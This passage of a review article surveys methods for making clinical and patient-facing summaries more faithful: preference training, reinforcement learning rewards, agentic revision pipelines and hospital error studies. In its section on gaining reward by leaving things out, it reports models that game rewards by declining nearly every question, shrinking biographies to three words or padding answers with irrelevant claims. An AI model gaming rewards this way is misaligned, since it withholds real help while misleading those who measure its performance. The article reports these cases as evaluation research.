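|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
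| Best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone changed little, so the improvement seems to come from comparing them with rejected summaries. This fine-tuning also did no harm, which suggests that the content of the doctors' texts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the problems with the discharge instructions. In the best-of-eight baseline, the untrained model writes eight summaries and the verifier picks one. VERI-DPO did better while writing only one summary, and its summaries were longer and contained more supported claims.

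The verifier's figures overstate the improvement, because the training favoured summaries that the verifier scored highly. The contradiction rate fell by 82% when measured by the verifier, but by only 45% when measured by GPT-4o. Two researchers in clinical text generation also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which system had written them. In their 100 judgements, they found VERI-DPO more faithful 56 times and the untrained model 18 times. They also preferred VERI-DPO for preserving important information, by 47 to 20. Agreement between the two was only fair, and neither was a practising clinician.

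The team then changed how they built the pairs. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO left the contradiction rate at about 10% by both judges, so DPO training alone does not explain the gain. Removing claim-count matching and the other controls on content and repetition made the output worse in ways the verifier did not detect. The contradiction rate by the verifier was still low, at 1.6%, but GPT-4o found more contradictions than with the full method (8.6% against 7.4%), and repetition was five times as high.

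Results were less encouraging in the largest test, which used 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and no further training. The contradiction rate fell only from 11.2% to 10.2% by GPT-4o's count, and 54% of summaries still contained at least one contradicted claim. The share of unaddressed claims fell by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%. As with the discharge instructions, preference training reduced unsupported content much more than contradictions. The number of claims per summary stayed at 10.0, so the model did not improve by making fewer claims.

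### Pairs made by editing

Two years earlier, *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made preference pairs without a detector. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 edited discharge instructions from MIMIC-III, either making a doctor's reference worse, so that the original became the preferred version, or trying to improve a summary by GPT-2, a small older model.

The edits added or removed details. Unlike most definitions of hallucination, the team's covers omitting important information and including unimportant information, even if everything in the text is true. In one example, a woman had bled heavily while taking blood thinners, and her instructions listed symptoms that needed immediate medical attention. GPT-4 removed shortness of breath and palpitations from the list. A doctor reviewing the edit noted that the patient might then ignore those symptoms. Such pairs teach a model not to leave out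 warnings, which a detector that only checks what a summary contains cannot do.

The two versions in a pair often share most of their words, so DPO raises and lowers the probability of many of the same words at once. The team therefore also tried SALT, which aligns the two texts. It raises the probability of shared words and words found only in the preferred version, and applies an unlikelihood loss to words found only in the rejected version.

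Two medical students used 50 summaries to compare the results with those of ordinary fine-tuning. When the rejected versions in training were references that GPT-4 had made worse, Llama 2 7B won 60% of comparisons after DPO and 74% after SALT. The 60% could easily be due to chance. The preferred versions in the training pairs were the doctors' own texts, including any unsupported facts. Those facts mostly appear in both versions, so their effects roughly cancel out in DPO, but SALT makes the model more likely to generate them.

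Training on pairs based on improved GPT-2 summaries made Llama 2 worse than fine-tuning alone, with ROUGE-L falling from 38.0 to 34.9 after DPO with GPT-4's edits. Mishra and colleagues suspect that corrections to such weak summaries were too simple for Llama 2 to learn from. Many pairs may also have marked the worse summary as preferred, since a doctor and two medical students who reviewed a sample of ten preferred GPT-4's improved version only 27% of the time. The two 2026 studies on hospital notes avoided the first problem by taking rejected summaries from the model they were training.

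Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, studied how the benefit depends on the size of the model. They worked with news articles, not medical text. To make the rejected summaries, they replaced names and numbers in the references with similar false values, then had a language model reword some sentences and slip in baseless details. GPT-4o measured the share of statements in each output that were faithful to the source:

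| Qwen2.5 model size (parameters) | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning disappeared at 3 billion parameters, and even at the smallest size it was no larger than the variation between measurements. Constructed errors may be too easy for a larger model to learn much from, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Llama in both hospital studies learned from its own drafts. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested nine variants of DPO on medical models that read images as well as text. The variants reduced severe hallucinations but did not consistently beat supervised fine-tuning.

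How the errors were spread through the rejected summaries also mattered. For the smallest model, faithfulness was 0.77 with light rewording but 0.71 with heavy rewording, below the result of supervised fine-tuning. Lakara and colleagues think heavy rewording changes the style of the rejected summary, so the model learns to prefer a style instead of faithful content. Using three rejected summaries for each preferred one was no better than using one.

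## Reinforcement learning with rewards for readability and for supported claims

The pairs in DPO usually stay fixed while the model changes, so late in training the model may be learning from summaries it would no longer write. Reinforcement learning, which the FaithLens team used to train a detector, avoids this by scoring new summaries the model writes throughout training. The score, called the reward, can be anything a program can calculate, such as a reading grade or the share of statements that a model judge finds supported. The model learns whatever raises the reward, including tricks its developers did not want.

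### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Several recent medical studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of summaries of the same source, and each summary gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

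Suppose four summaries score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.75, so the differences from it are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The standard deviation is

√((0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²) ÷ 4) ≈ 0.112

and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the first two summaries less probable and the other two more probable, with the largest changes for the worst and the best. The division by 4 follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by 3, another common convention, would give ±1.16 and ±0.39, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that this choice affects how informative the advantages are.

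Scores of 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 would produce the same advantages, although differences that small might only be noise in the judge. If all four scores were equal, the model would learn nothing from the group.

The *Klear-Reasoner* formula averages each summary's advantage over its words, so a bad summary gets a weaker correction per word if it is long. For example, an advantage of −1.34 works out at −0.0134 per word in a 100-word summary but only −0.0067 in a 200-word one. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects a bias towards longer outputs.

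### Early rewards for radiology findings and simple words

Before GRPO existed, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, used rewards to train a model that condenses a radiologist's findings on a chest X-ray into a summary for other doctors. They wanted to penalise summaries that reverse a finding, an error ROUGE can miss.

Their reward came from a program that recorded which conditions the model's summary and the radiologist's summary each reported. The reward was the share of conditions on which the two agreed, so missing a condition lowered it as much as inventing one. Training made a sampled summary more probable if its reward was higher than that of the model's greedy output. The team also kept the ordinary loss on the reference summary and added a reward for ROUGE.

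On reports from Stanford's hospital, the F1 score for reported conditions rose from 55.9 to 64.5. Training with the ROUGE reward but without the factual one raised it almost as much, to 63.2. The stock phrase "no significant interval change" appeared in 34% of the old model's summaries and 24% of the new one's, compared with 17% of the radiologists'. Two radiologists compared the old and new models on 50 reports and judged the new model more correct in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%, but more fluent in only 7% and less fluent in 33%.

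The reward doesn't measure whether the model's summary agrees with the findings. If the radiologist left a condition out of their summary, a model that correctly reported it would lose points. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) extended such rewards to medical entities and the relations between them.

Phatak, Savage and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning (TESLEA)*, applied rewards to plain-language rewriting. They trained BART on the Cochrane pairs of Devaraj and colleagues with three rewards:

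- relevance, the similarity in meaning between the output and the reference
- reading grade, compared with the grade of the reference
- word simplicity, which depends on whether the words the model adds are more common than those it removes

None of them tests whether the source supports the output. TESLEA's outputs had an average grade of 11.8, almost the same as with the jargon penalty and well below the average with plain fine-tuning. In a sample of 50, its outputs averaged 131 tokens, less than half the length of the references.

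Three experts rated 51 of the outputs from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.34 for fluency and 4.24 for coherence, but 3.78 for factuality and 3.79 for informativeness. The experts did not rate any other model, so we can't tell from these scores whether the rewards helped or did harm. The most common false statement was again an invented date for the evidence. The relevance reward may encourage this, since many of the reference texts include a sentence dating the evidence.

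*Health Text Simplification* (Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to cancer education. It dropped the word-frequency reward because that reward could penalise medically important words that are rare in general text.

### A reward for supported claims

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, at the software company Oracle, made factual support the whole reward. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes SOAP notes from conversations between doctors and patients. These notes are for clinicians, not patients. The reward comes from DocLens, an existing evaluation method that compares texts claim by claim:

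1. Before training, GPT-4o splits each conversation into short claims, which the team stores.
2. During training, the model writes three notes for a conversation, and GPT-4o splits each of them into claims.
3. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports.
4. Recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note supports.
5. The reward is ten times the resulting F1 score.

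This needs no human-written notes, so the model can't learn unsupported details from references, as the models trained on discharge instructions did.

The F1 score penalises both invention and omission, but it weights all claims equally. Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims, and a note correctly gives 13 of them and nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.65, for a reward of 7.9. If the note omits the instruction to stop lisinopril, the reward falls to 7.5. If it reverses the instruction, the reward falls to 7.3. Reversing the instruction therefore lowers the reward by only 0.2 points more than omitting it, and by the same amount as getting a trivial detail wrong.

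Jhaveri and colleagues also tried gating, which sets the reward to zero when F1 is below 0.6. They subtract the mean reward from each note's reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. Without gating, three notes with rewards of 5.9, 6.1 and 6.5 differ from their mean by −0.27, −0.07 and +0.33. With gating, the first reward becomes 0, and the differences become −4.2, +1.9 and +2.3. Gating therefore pushes the model strongly away from notes below the threshold, even when they are barely worse than the others.

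Training used 800 conversations. The team then tested the model on 200 more from the same collection and on ACI-Bench, a separate benchmark:

| Model | Same collection: precision | Same collection: recall | ACI-Bench: precision | ACI-Bench: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.886 | 0.652 |
| Claim reward, three passes through the data | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.908 | 0.697 |
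| Claim reward with gating, two passes | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.896 | 0.696 |

On the first test, the share of unsupported claims fell by about a third, from 15.6% to 10.1%. On ACI-Bench it fell by only about a fifth, from 11.4% to 9.2%. The notes still left out about 30% of the claims in the conversations, though many of these may not have belonged in a note. Gating gave similar results with one fewer pass.

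These scores come from the same GPT-4o procedure that supplied the reward, so they probably overstate the improvement, as the verifier's scores did for VERI-DPO. Jhaveri and colleagues had no clinicians rate the notes. They used GPT-5 as their outside judge on ACI-Bench, and it favoured the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity and counted fewer hallucinations in them. Their abstract also lists factuality among the gains, but the two models nearly tied on it. The test was not blind, because the prompt labelled one note "Base" and the other "GRPO", which could have revealed which was supposed to be better.

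The closest thing to a repetition comes from Thailand. Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, on 300 Thai consultations with several rewards, including one modelled on Jhaveri and colleagues' method. These are the results on 50 other consultations:

| Reward | Statements supported by the conversation | Reference facts covered |
|---|---|---|
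| No training | 84.7% | 38.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 86.8% | 33.9% |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference note | 81.4% | 48.8% |
| Supported claims and coverage | 83.5% | 61.4% |
| The same, plus finding facts and ranking their importance | 87.1% | 62.1% |

The claim-based reward greatly improved coverage but did not raise precision, perhaps because coverage started at 38% and had more room to improve than precision, which was already 85%. Rewarding ROUGE-L made the notes less complete, although it had helped in the radiology study. Matching the reference's words may work better for radiology summaries because they contain only a few facts.

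The last row of the table is an attempt to deal with the equal weighting of claims. Before writing the note, the model lists the facts in the conversation and assigns each to one of six levels of clinical importance. It earns extra reward if the list and the levels are right. (The model in this row also had a different prompt, which accounts for part of the gain in precision.)

Here too, the scores in the table were also the training rewards, and the team had validated their judges against only one physician. On a second set of consultations, the precision of the models rewarded for supported claims and coverage fell from 87–88% to 65–70% when the hand-typed transcripts were replaced with automatic speech recognition, which a hospital would normally use.

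Using this kind of reward for patient summaries would also discourage added explanations, because the source does not support them.

### Rewarding readability without accuracy

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, rewarded only readability. Their task was health question answering, with questions like "How can I quit smoking?", so the model had no source to be faithful to. The reward was

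reward = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × share of professional terms + γ × triviality)

where triviality is 1 for a trivial answer and 0 otherwise. The best reward goes to an answer at exactly grade 6 with no medical terms. The team trained three models on this reward with GRPO and with a variant that concentrates the reward on words that are professional terms.

To measure accuracy, they turned 533 expert-reviewed answers into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o-mini then read the trained model's answer to each question and chose an option. They revised questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from its own knowledge, so a low score suggests that the trained model's answers were wrong or incomplete.

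The GRPO variant lowered the reading grade by 41% on average and the share of professional terms by 73%, but accuracy often fell, especially for factual questions and requests for advice. One answer about cholesterol drugs still mentioned statins but merged the other drug classes into one vague sentence. As with the readability penalty on Cochrane reviews, making the text easier to read made its content worse, although here the main problem was omission.

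Wang, Clark and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with research abstracts from many fields in *Improving scholarship accessibility with reinforcement learning*. They rewarded the model for using common words and short sentences. When training went on too long, its output became more readable but lost language quality and meaning, so they kept the version from just before this happened.

### Gaining reward by leaving things out

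A model can also gain reward by saying less, which VERI-DPO was designed to prevent. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found several cases of this when they tried to reproduce five methods for making general text more factual.

One method, KnowRL, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

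2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is more than 1 only if p is above two thirds. For harder questions, it pays to decline. In several training runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the time. The version that KnowRL's developers had released raised its reported accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7% on 500 questions, because the score ignored questions it declined. The number of correct answers actually fell from nine to two.

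Another method, FAITH, shortened biographies from 274 words to 3. Its biographies had the highest precision of the five methods but contained an average of 0.4 supported claims each.

Including recall in the reward, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, keeps this strategy from increasing the reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a method for medical reasoning, instead makes one reward conditional on another. The model earns the reward for a correct answer only if the evidence it cites supports every statement in its reasoning.

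Rewarding more content can cause the opposite problem by encouraging irrelevant claims. A method called FactGRPO bases most of its reward on S ÷ (1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.73, and one with 16 out of 20 gets 0.76, although 80% of the claims are supported in both. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies their FactGRPO model wrote, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. In a patient summary, general advice about healthy eating could raise the reward in the same way while making the lisinopril instruction harder to find.

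### Repeating the experiments

None of the five methods fully reproduced its published results. These are the figures for FactGRPO, before and after training:

| | Published | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| Precision on fact-seeking questions | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| Supported claims per answer, fact-seeking questions | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

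When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results, precision rose about a tenth as much as in the original study, and the answers became less detailed instead of more. But they ran only 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The average reward barely rose during training. They describe the result as a test of a tenth of the training budget, not of the method, so it doesn't show that the original claims were wrong.

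They also used all five methods to train the same base model and compared the results on the same tests. Only two improvements over the untrained model were significant. FAITH had higher precision, which was misleading because its answers were very short, and FactGRPO made one small gain after irrelevant claims were removed. The three methods that trained on rewards did no better as a group than the two that used preference data collected in advance.

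The measurement method affected the results more than training did. When the team checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. Two runs of the claim extractor on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. The reward used by Jhaveri and colleagues also depends on a language model to split notes into claims, although they call it deterministic. A two-point gain in precision on ACI-Bench could depend on how that model divides the text.

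The general-text results may not carry over fully to medical rewriting. Precision should be easier to improve when a model summarises a hospital note, because the facts are in its input, than when it writes a biography from memory. Still, most medical studies of training methods have small test sets and were each done by a single team, and many use judges related to the training signal. Until such a result is repeated, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The Thai study suggests caution even about the direction, since coverage improved again with the claim-based reward but precision did not.

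Amatya and colleagues recommend using common tests and reporting the number of claims and refusals alongside precision. Repeating Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment would take fairly little computing power, because they trained on a single graphics card. A useful repetition would add several training runs and clinicians who don't know which model wrote each note. The radiology study would be harder to repeat exactly, since its reports came from the private records of two hospitals.

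## AgenticSum and other methods that check and revise during generation

Preference training and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually can't change them, and one that runs an open model may lack the hardware or the labelled notes. Either hospital can still choose what text the model reads, have the model check and revise its draft, or change how the program picks each word. Flores and colleagues' reranking of partial texts left the model's weights unchanged, as did the detector-guided revision that Seethakantha and colleagues tried without training.

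### The stages of AgenticSum

Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, built such a system around Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that they did not train further. It has five parts, which they call agents:

1. FocusAgent scores every sentence of the source and keeps a fixed share of them.
2. DraftAgent writes a summary from the sentences that remain.
3. HallucinationDetectorAgent flags sentences in the draft that the full source doesn't seem to support.
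4. FixAgent rewrites the flagged sentences, using the shortened source.
5. ClinicalSupervisorAgent decides whether to repeat steps 3 and 4. Despite the name, it is a stopping rule and involves no clinician.

Selection and flagging both use attention, the weights that determine how much each token in the text so far influences the model's next step. The published score for selecting a sentence is

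score = sum of all attention weights within the sentence ÷ (H × T)

where T is the number of tokens in the sentence and H the number of attention heads (sets of weights that the model calculates in parallel). In a standard language model, each token's weights add up to 1 in every head. The sum is therefore H × T, and every sentence scores exactly 1. This formula can't rank sentences, so the program behind the results presumably calculates something else.

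Selection can also lose vital facts. In the paper's example of a woman with abdominal pain, neither the shortened note nor the draft mentions her allergy to iodine and contrast dye. FixAgent cannot restore this fact because it receives only the shortened note and rewrites only what the detector has flagged.

The detector combines two signals. One is the share of attention that goes to the source rather than to the summary written so far. If 60% of the attention behind a word is on the note and 40% is on earlier words of the summary, the word scores 0.6. A sentence's score is the average for its words, and the detector flags sentences with low scores. This could catch text generated mostly from the model's own earlier output, but a high score doesn't mean that the sentence agrees with the note, because the model could attend closely to the line about lisinopril and still write "Keep taking".

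The other signal comes from a language model prompted to reject anything the source does not state explicitly. In one case, the detector caught a summary that called the patient a "10-year-old male" when the source said he had been well "until 10 days ago". The prompt forbids inference and medical knowledge, so the model would also reject added explanations. This matters less for the documents Piya and Beheshti used, because both the hospital courses from MIMIC-IV and the SOAP notes from a set of 1,473 consultations were written for clinicians.

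Revision stops after a set number of rounds, when the average attention score settles, or when a check flags no new sentences. If FixAgent fails to repair a sentence and the detector flags it again, that flag doesn't count as new, so the system can release the summary with a known error.

Piya and Beheshti do not report running times, but their algorithm can be used to estimate the number of model calls. Suppose a draft has eight sentences and is revised twice. Checking each sentence separately, as the algorithm specifies, takes 1 draft, 2 revisions and 3 × 8 checks, or 27 calls instead of one. If each check covers the whole summary, as in the printed prompt, the total is 6. Selection adds a short pass for every sentence in the source. The system also needs the attention weights, which commercial services don't normally provide, so a hospital would have to run an open model.

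### Scores, survey and a missing suicide plan

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the summaries from 1 to 5. The table compares AgenticSum with the same base model writing in one pass:

| | Hospital notes: one pass | Hospital notes: AgenticSum | Consultations: one pass | Consultations: AgenticSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 2.11 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Factual consistency | 3.79 | 4.01 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
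| Completeness | 3.25 | 3.43 | 3.14 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.38 | 3.88 | 4.38 | 4.23 |
| ROUGE-L (out of 100) | 10.7 | 21.6 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

The judge's scores rose slightly for faithfulness and fell for coherence, at least on hospital notes. ConTextual, an earlier system by the same researchers, scored higher for factual consistency on both datasets (4.55 and 4.67).

The doubling of ROUGE-L is harder to explain. On hospital notes, the score was 11.3 with selection alone, 11.4 with correction added, and 21.6 with the supervisor added as well. The supervisor never edits the text, and better stopping decisions seem unlikely to double how closely a summary matches the doctor's wording.

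The survey results look much stronger. Twenty-three people, eight of them with a medical or doctoral degree, read three notes, each with a one-pass draft and AgenticSum's revision. They rated how severe the hallucination was from 1 (none) to 5. The average fell from 3.74 for the draft to 1.91 for the revision on a psychiatric note, from 3.91 to 2.09 on a heart and lung case, and from 4.13 to 1.96 on a cancer case. Between 78% and 91% of participants picked the draft as having more hallucinated content.

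But every draft in the survey contained hallucinations, so the survey tested whether the system can repair a bad summary and couldn't measure how often it damages a good one. The differences were statistically significant across participants, but the survey used only three notes, and adding participants would not make those notes more representative.

A summary can still have omissions and unsupported statements after its hallucination score falls, as another of the paper's examples shows. A man with severe depression had come in with nausea so bad that he had planned to kill himself with carbon monoxide. The draft said he had "a history of car accidents". FixAgent removed this, along with a doctor's name and a false report of a normal examination, and the score fell from 4.2 to 1.8. Neither version mentions the suicidal thoughts or the plan. The corrected version still describes him as cooperative,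 with a "linear and goal-directed" thought process, though the printed note supports neither statement.

### Revision that removes doubt

Asking a model to criticise and improve its own text requires no access to its internals, so the method can also be used with commercial models. *Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification* (Yang, Cherian and Vucetic, 2024) tested this on 40 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-3.5 was given four roles: a writer that produced a plain version, a "radiologist" and a "patient" that commented on it, and a reviewer that summarised their comments and decided whether the writer should try again.

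A human radiologist rated the results from 1 to 5. When the first draft came from a simple prompt, revision raised simplicity from 3.10 to 4.20 but lowered correctness from 4.73 to 4.65 and completeness from 4.90 to 4.68. When the first prompt told the model to reason before answering, revision raised correctness from 4.50 to 4.63. The changes in correctness are tiny; the drop amounts to a total of three rating points across 40 sentences.

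The radiologist found eight errors in the 80 revised sentences. One report described spots as "too small to characterize, probably simple cysts", but the revised version called them cysts. Another revision described shrunken kidneys as "not functioning well", which a scan can't show. A third described a patient who had once had a hysterectomy as "in the recovery phase". Yang and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes invented information when revising in response to feedback. However, they don't print the earlier drafts, so "probably" may have disappeared before the revision began.

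Feedback from a patient's point of view may encourage this kind of error. The eight lay readers in the study, all computer science students, liked versions that told them how serious a finding was, with phrases like "usually a good sign". This preference had some basis, since they judged severity correctly 38% of the time from the original sentences alone and 52% of the time when they also had the best revised version. But "probably" doesn't give a clear answer, and revising the text to satisfy a reader who wants one can lead a model to drop the word.

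The problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-3.5 and in tasks other than revision. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three newer models on 1,200 hospital and pathology documents containing 9,184 expressions such as "possible pneumonia", each assigned to one of five levels of certainty. The models wrote handover summaries for clinicians and plain versions for patients. Without special instructions, they kept the original level less than half the time and turned about two in five expressions into definite statements. Explicitly telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this. Reviewers found only 82% of a sample of the labels correct, so some apparent failures may be labelling errors, but most can't be. A hospital could check separately for words like "probably" and "cannot exclude", which a general search for false statements might overlook.

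### Adding outside knowledge to the prompt

Another approach is to give the model related research as background. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested this on 200 completed clinical trials, of which 146 were about cancer, 34 about mental health and 20 about type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial for clinicians, patients and the payers who decide which treatments to cover, producing 1,800 summaries in total. The models then wrote all the summaries again with ten related research abstracts in the prompt, as background only.

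The program chose abstracts mainly by similarity to the trial's description, and moved an abstract up the ranking if a knowledge graph linked it to one of the trial's drugs or diseases. The graph (a database of such links) ends in 2020, covers only 57% of the abstracts and has no entries for pembrolizumab, a major cancer drug. Any benefit may therefore have come from the abstracts rather than the graph.

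An entailment metric compared each sentence with the trial record. The average probability of support rose by 0.0125, from a starting level between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on the model, with p below 0.0001. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the abstracts really made no difference. It depends on the size of the effect and also on the number of comparisons, because random variation averages out. Suppose that the change from one summary to its counterpart typically varies by 0.12 (the standard deviation). With 1,800 pairs, the standard error of the average change is

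0.12 ÷ √1,800 ≈ 0.0028

so a gain of 0.0125 is more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With 50 pairs, the standard error would be 0.017, and the same gain would be indistinguishable from noise. (Williams used a test based on ranks, but the number of pairs has a similar effect there.) The nine summaries of each trial share a source and a set of abstracts, so they are not fully independent and the real evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

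The gain is still small. The share of sentences that the metric counted as supported rose by 0.013. For ten-sentence summaries, that is about one more supported sentence in every eight summaries.

It is also doubtful whether the metric measured unsupported claims. One annotator scored 51 of the original summaries, and unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55 on a scale where 3 is faultless. The metric had almost no correlation with those scores (−0.058). Williams attributes this to plausible additions that don't contradict the record. A simpler explanation might be that the small classifier gave low scores to almost every sentence, even good paraphrases, and so could hardly tell paraphrases from inventions. In either case, the gain of 0.0125 does not show that the abstracts reduced unsupported claims.

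Outside definitions made the scores worse for radiology reports. In *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) looked up medical terms on Wikipedia and added the first sentence of each article to the prompt. On 5,000 test reports, a claim-by-claim support score fell from 0.321 to 0.174 for a small Qwen model without fine-tuning, and from 0.663 to 0.406 for a fine-tuned BioBART. As with Flores and colleagues' dictionary lookup, the search sometimes returned an article about a different meaning of the same word. The model did not always follow the prompt's instruction to ignore irrelevant definitions.

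Part of the drop may be harmless, because this score also penalises correct definitions. A separate measure of whether the summaries reported the same findings as the references fell only slightly (from 0.892 to 0.889 for Qwen, and from 0.934 to 0.922 for BioBART). Listing important terms from the report itself raised Qwen's support score to 0.413 but slightly lowered BioBART's.

### Highlighting the source

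Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, also pointed the model to terms already in the source. They used a program to highlight detailed medical phrases in blue in 15 discharge notes for heart patients, then prompted GPT-4o to focus on those phrases. The summaries covered 96% of the important information on average, compared with 88% without highlighting. They were more complete for 13 notes and about as complete for the other two.

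The number of false statements hardly changed, with two with highlighting and three without. One of the three replaced the "or" in "either aspiration pneumonia or" fluid in the lung with "and", so the patient appeared to have both. Highlighting seems to help with omissions, which most of the checks in this section miss. However, the evidence is thin because a doctoral student in computer science did all the scoring. The team also plans to have a model rewrite these summaries in plain language, which could bring back the errors.

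### Checking against the whole record

Most checks compare a summary with a single note, but *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a patient's diagnoses, medicines, test results and other records into a graph of linked facts. For each sentence of a hospital course, the system retrieves related facts, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B grades the sentence from strongly supported to contradicted. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, it found 90.9% of the contradicted statements, and 76.5% of its flags were correct (F1 0.831). Checking through a commercial API costs about $0.039 per patient.

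Those figures come from tests on errors planted by a language model, such as aspirin 81 mg changed to 325 mg, and the detector had trained on errors from the same process. By default, that process altered about 40% of suitable sentences. If the test sentences had a similar share of errors, the detector wrongly flagged nearly one in five correct sentences. In a summary where only 5% of sentences were contradicted, about four in five flags would then be false alarms.

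Real errors also differ from the detector's training examples. When Ye and colleagues ran the detector on 25 summaries by Meditron-7B, a medical model, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 84% of those as invented facts, a type that made up less than 5% of its training examples. In the main test, its F1 was only 0.11 for identifying invented facts and 0.15 for reversed negations. The detector may often have detected an error but mislabelled it, but these low scores still make it a poor basis for automatic correction. CuraView does not revise text, and the team excluded discharge instructions because much of their advice has no counterpart in the record.

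### Changing how the model picks words

Context-aware decoding works while the model is writing. At each step, the program calculates the probability of every possible next word twice, with and without the source, and favours words that the source makes more likely. In a common version, a word's new score is

p(with source)¹⁺ᵅ ÷ p(without source)ᵅ

where α sets the strength. Suppose that with the discharge note the model gives "Keep" 0.6 and "Stop" 0.3, and without it 0.8 and 0.1, because patients usually do continue their medicines. With α at 1, "Keep" scores 0.6² ÷ 0.8 = 0.45 and "Stop" scores 0.3² ÷ 0.1 = 0.9, so the model now writes the right word. If the note had not shifted the probabilities towards "Stop", the method would have had nothing to amplify.

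*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) found that context-aware decoding reduced factual errors in news summaries and in summaries that answer a question, but it also required more computation and slowed generation. The largest model tested had 11 billion parameters. The method does not appear to have been tested on text for patients. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (2024) restricted decoding with a structured medical vocabulary and also reduced hallucinations, especially for a smaller model, but its summaries were for clinicians.

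## Hospital studies: the error rates clinicians find

A hospital deciding whether to give patients model-written summaries needs to know how often an ordinary, prompted model gets something wrong. Several teams have had doctors check this, mostly on real hospital notes. The teams report hallucination rates from 1.5% to 64%, a range that is wide largely because some counted faulty sentences and others counted faulty summaries.

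### Fifty discharge summaries at NYU Langone

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 discharge summaries for patients. They chose these at random from the general medicine summaries that doctors at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, wrote in June 2023. Doctors on the team spent six weeks testing hundreds of versions of the prompt, aiming for a sixth-grade reading level (age 11 to 12). Each rewritten summary was a single page of questions and answers, with headings like "What brought me to the hospital".

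| | Original summaries | GPT-4 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,520 | 338 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 35.5 | 69.5 |
| Understandability checklist | 13% | 81% |

The last row shows the share of points earned on a standard checklist for patient education materials, which covers things like clarity, organisation and layout. Two of the study's authors, both doctors, did the scoring.

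To check accuracy, the team recruited 25 residents (doctors in specialist training) and had two of them compare each new version with the original. Of the 100 reviews, 54 gave the top rating, "completely correct". The other 46 reported some inaccuracy. Of these, 18 raised a safety concern, and only one rated the summary more wrong than right. The team classified 24 of the 46 as concerning omissions, 4 as concerning hallucinations and 18 as concerning something else.

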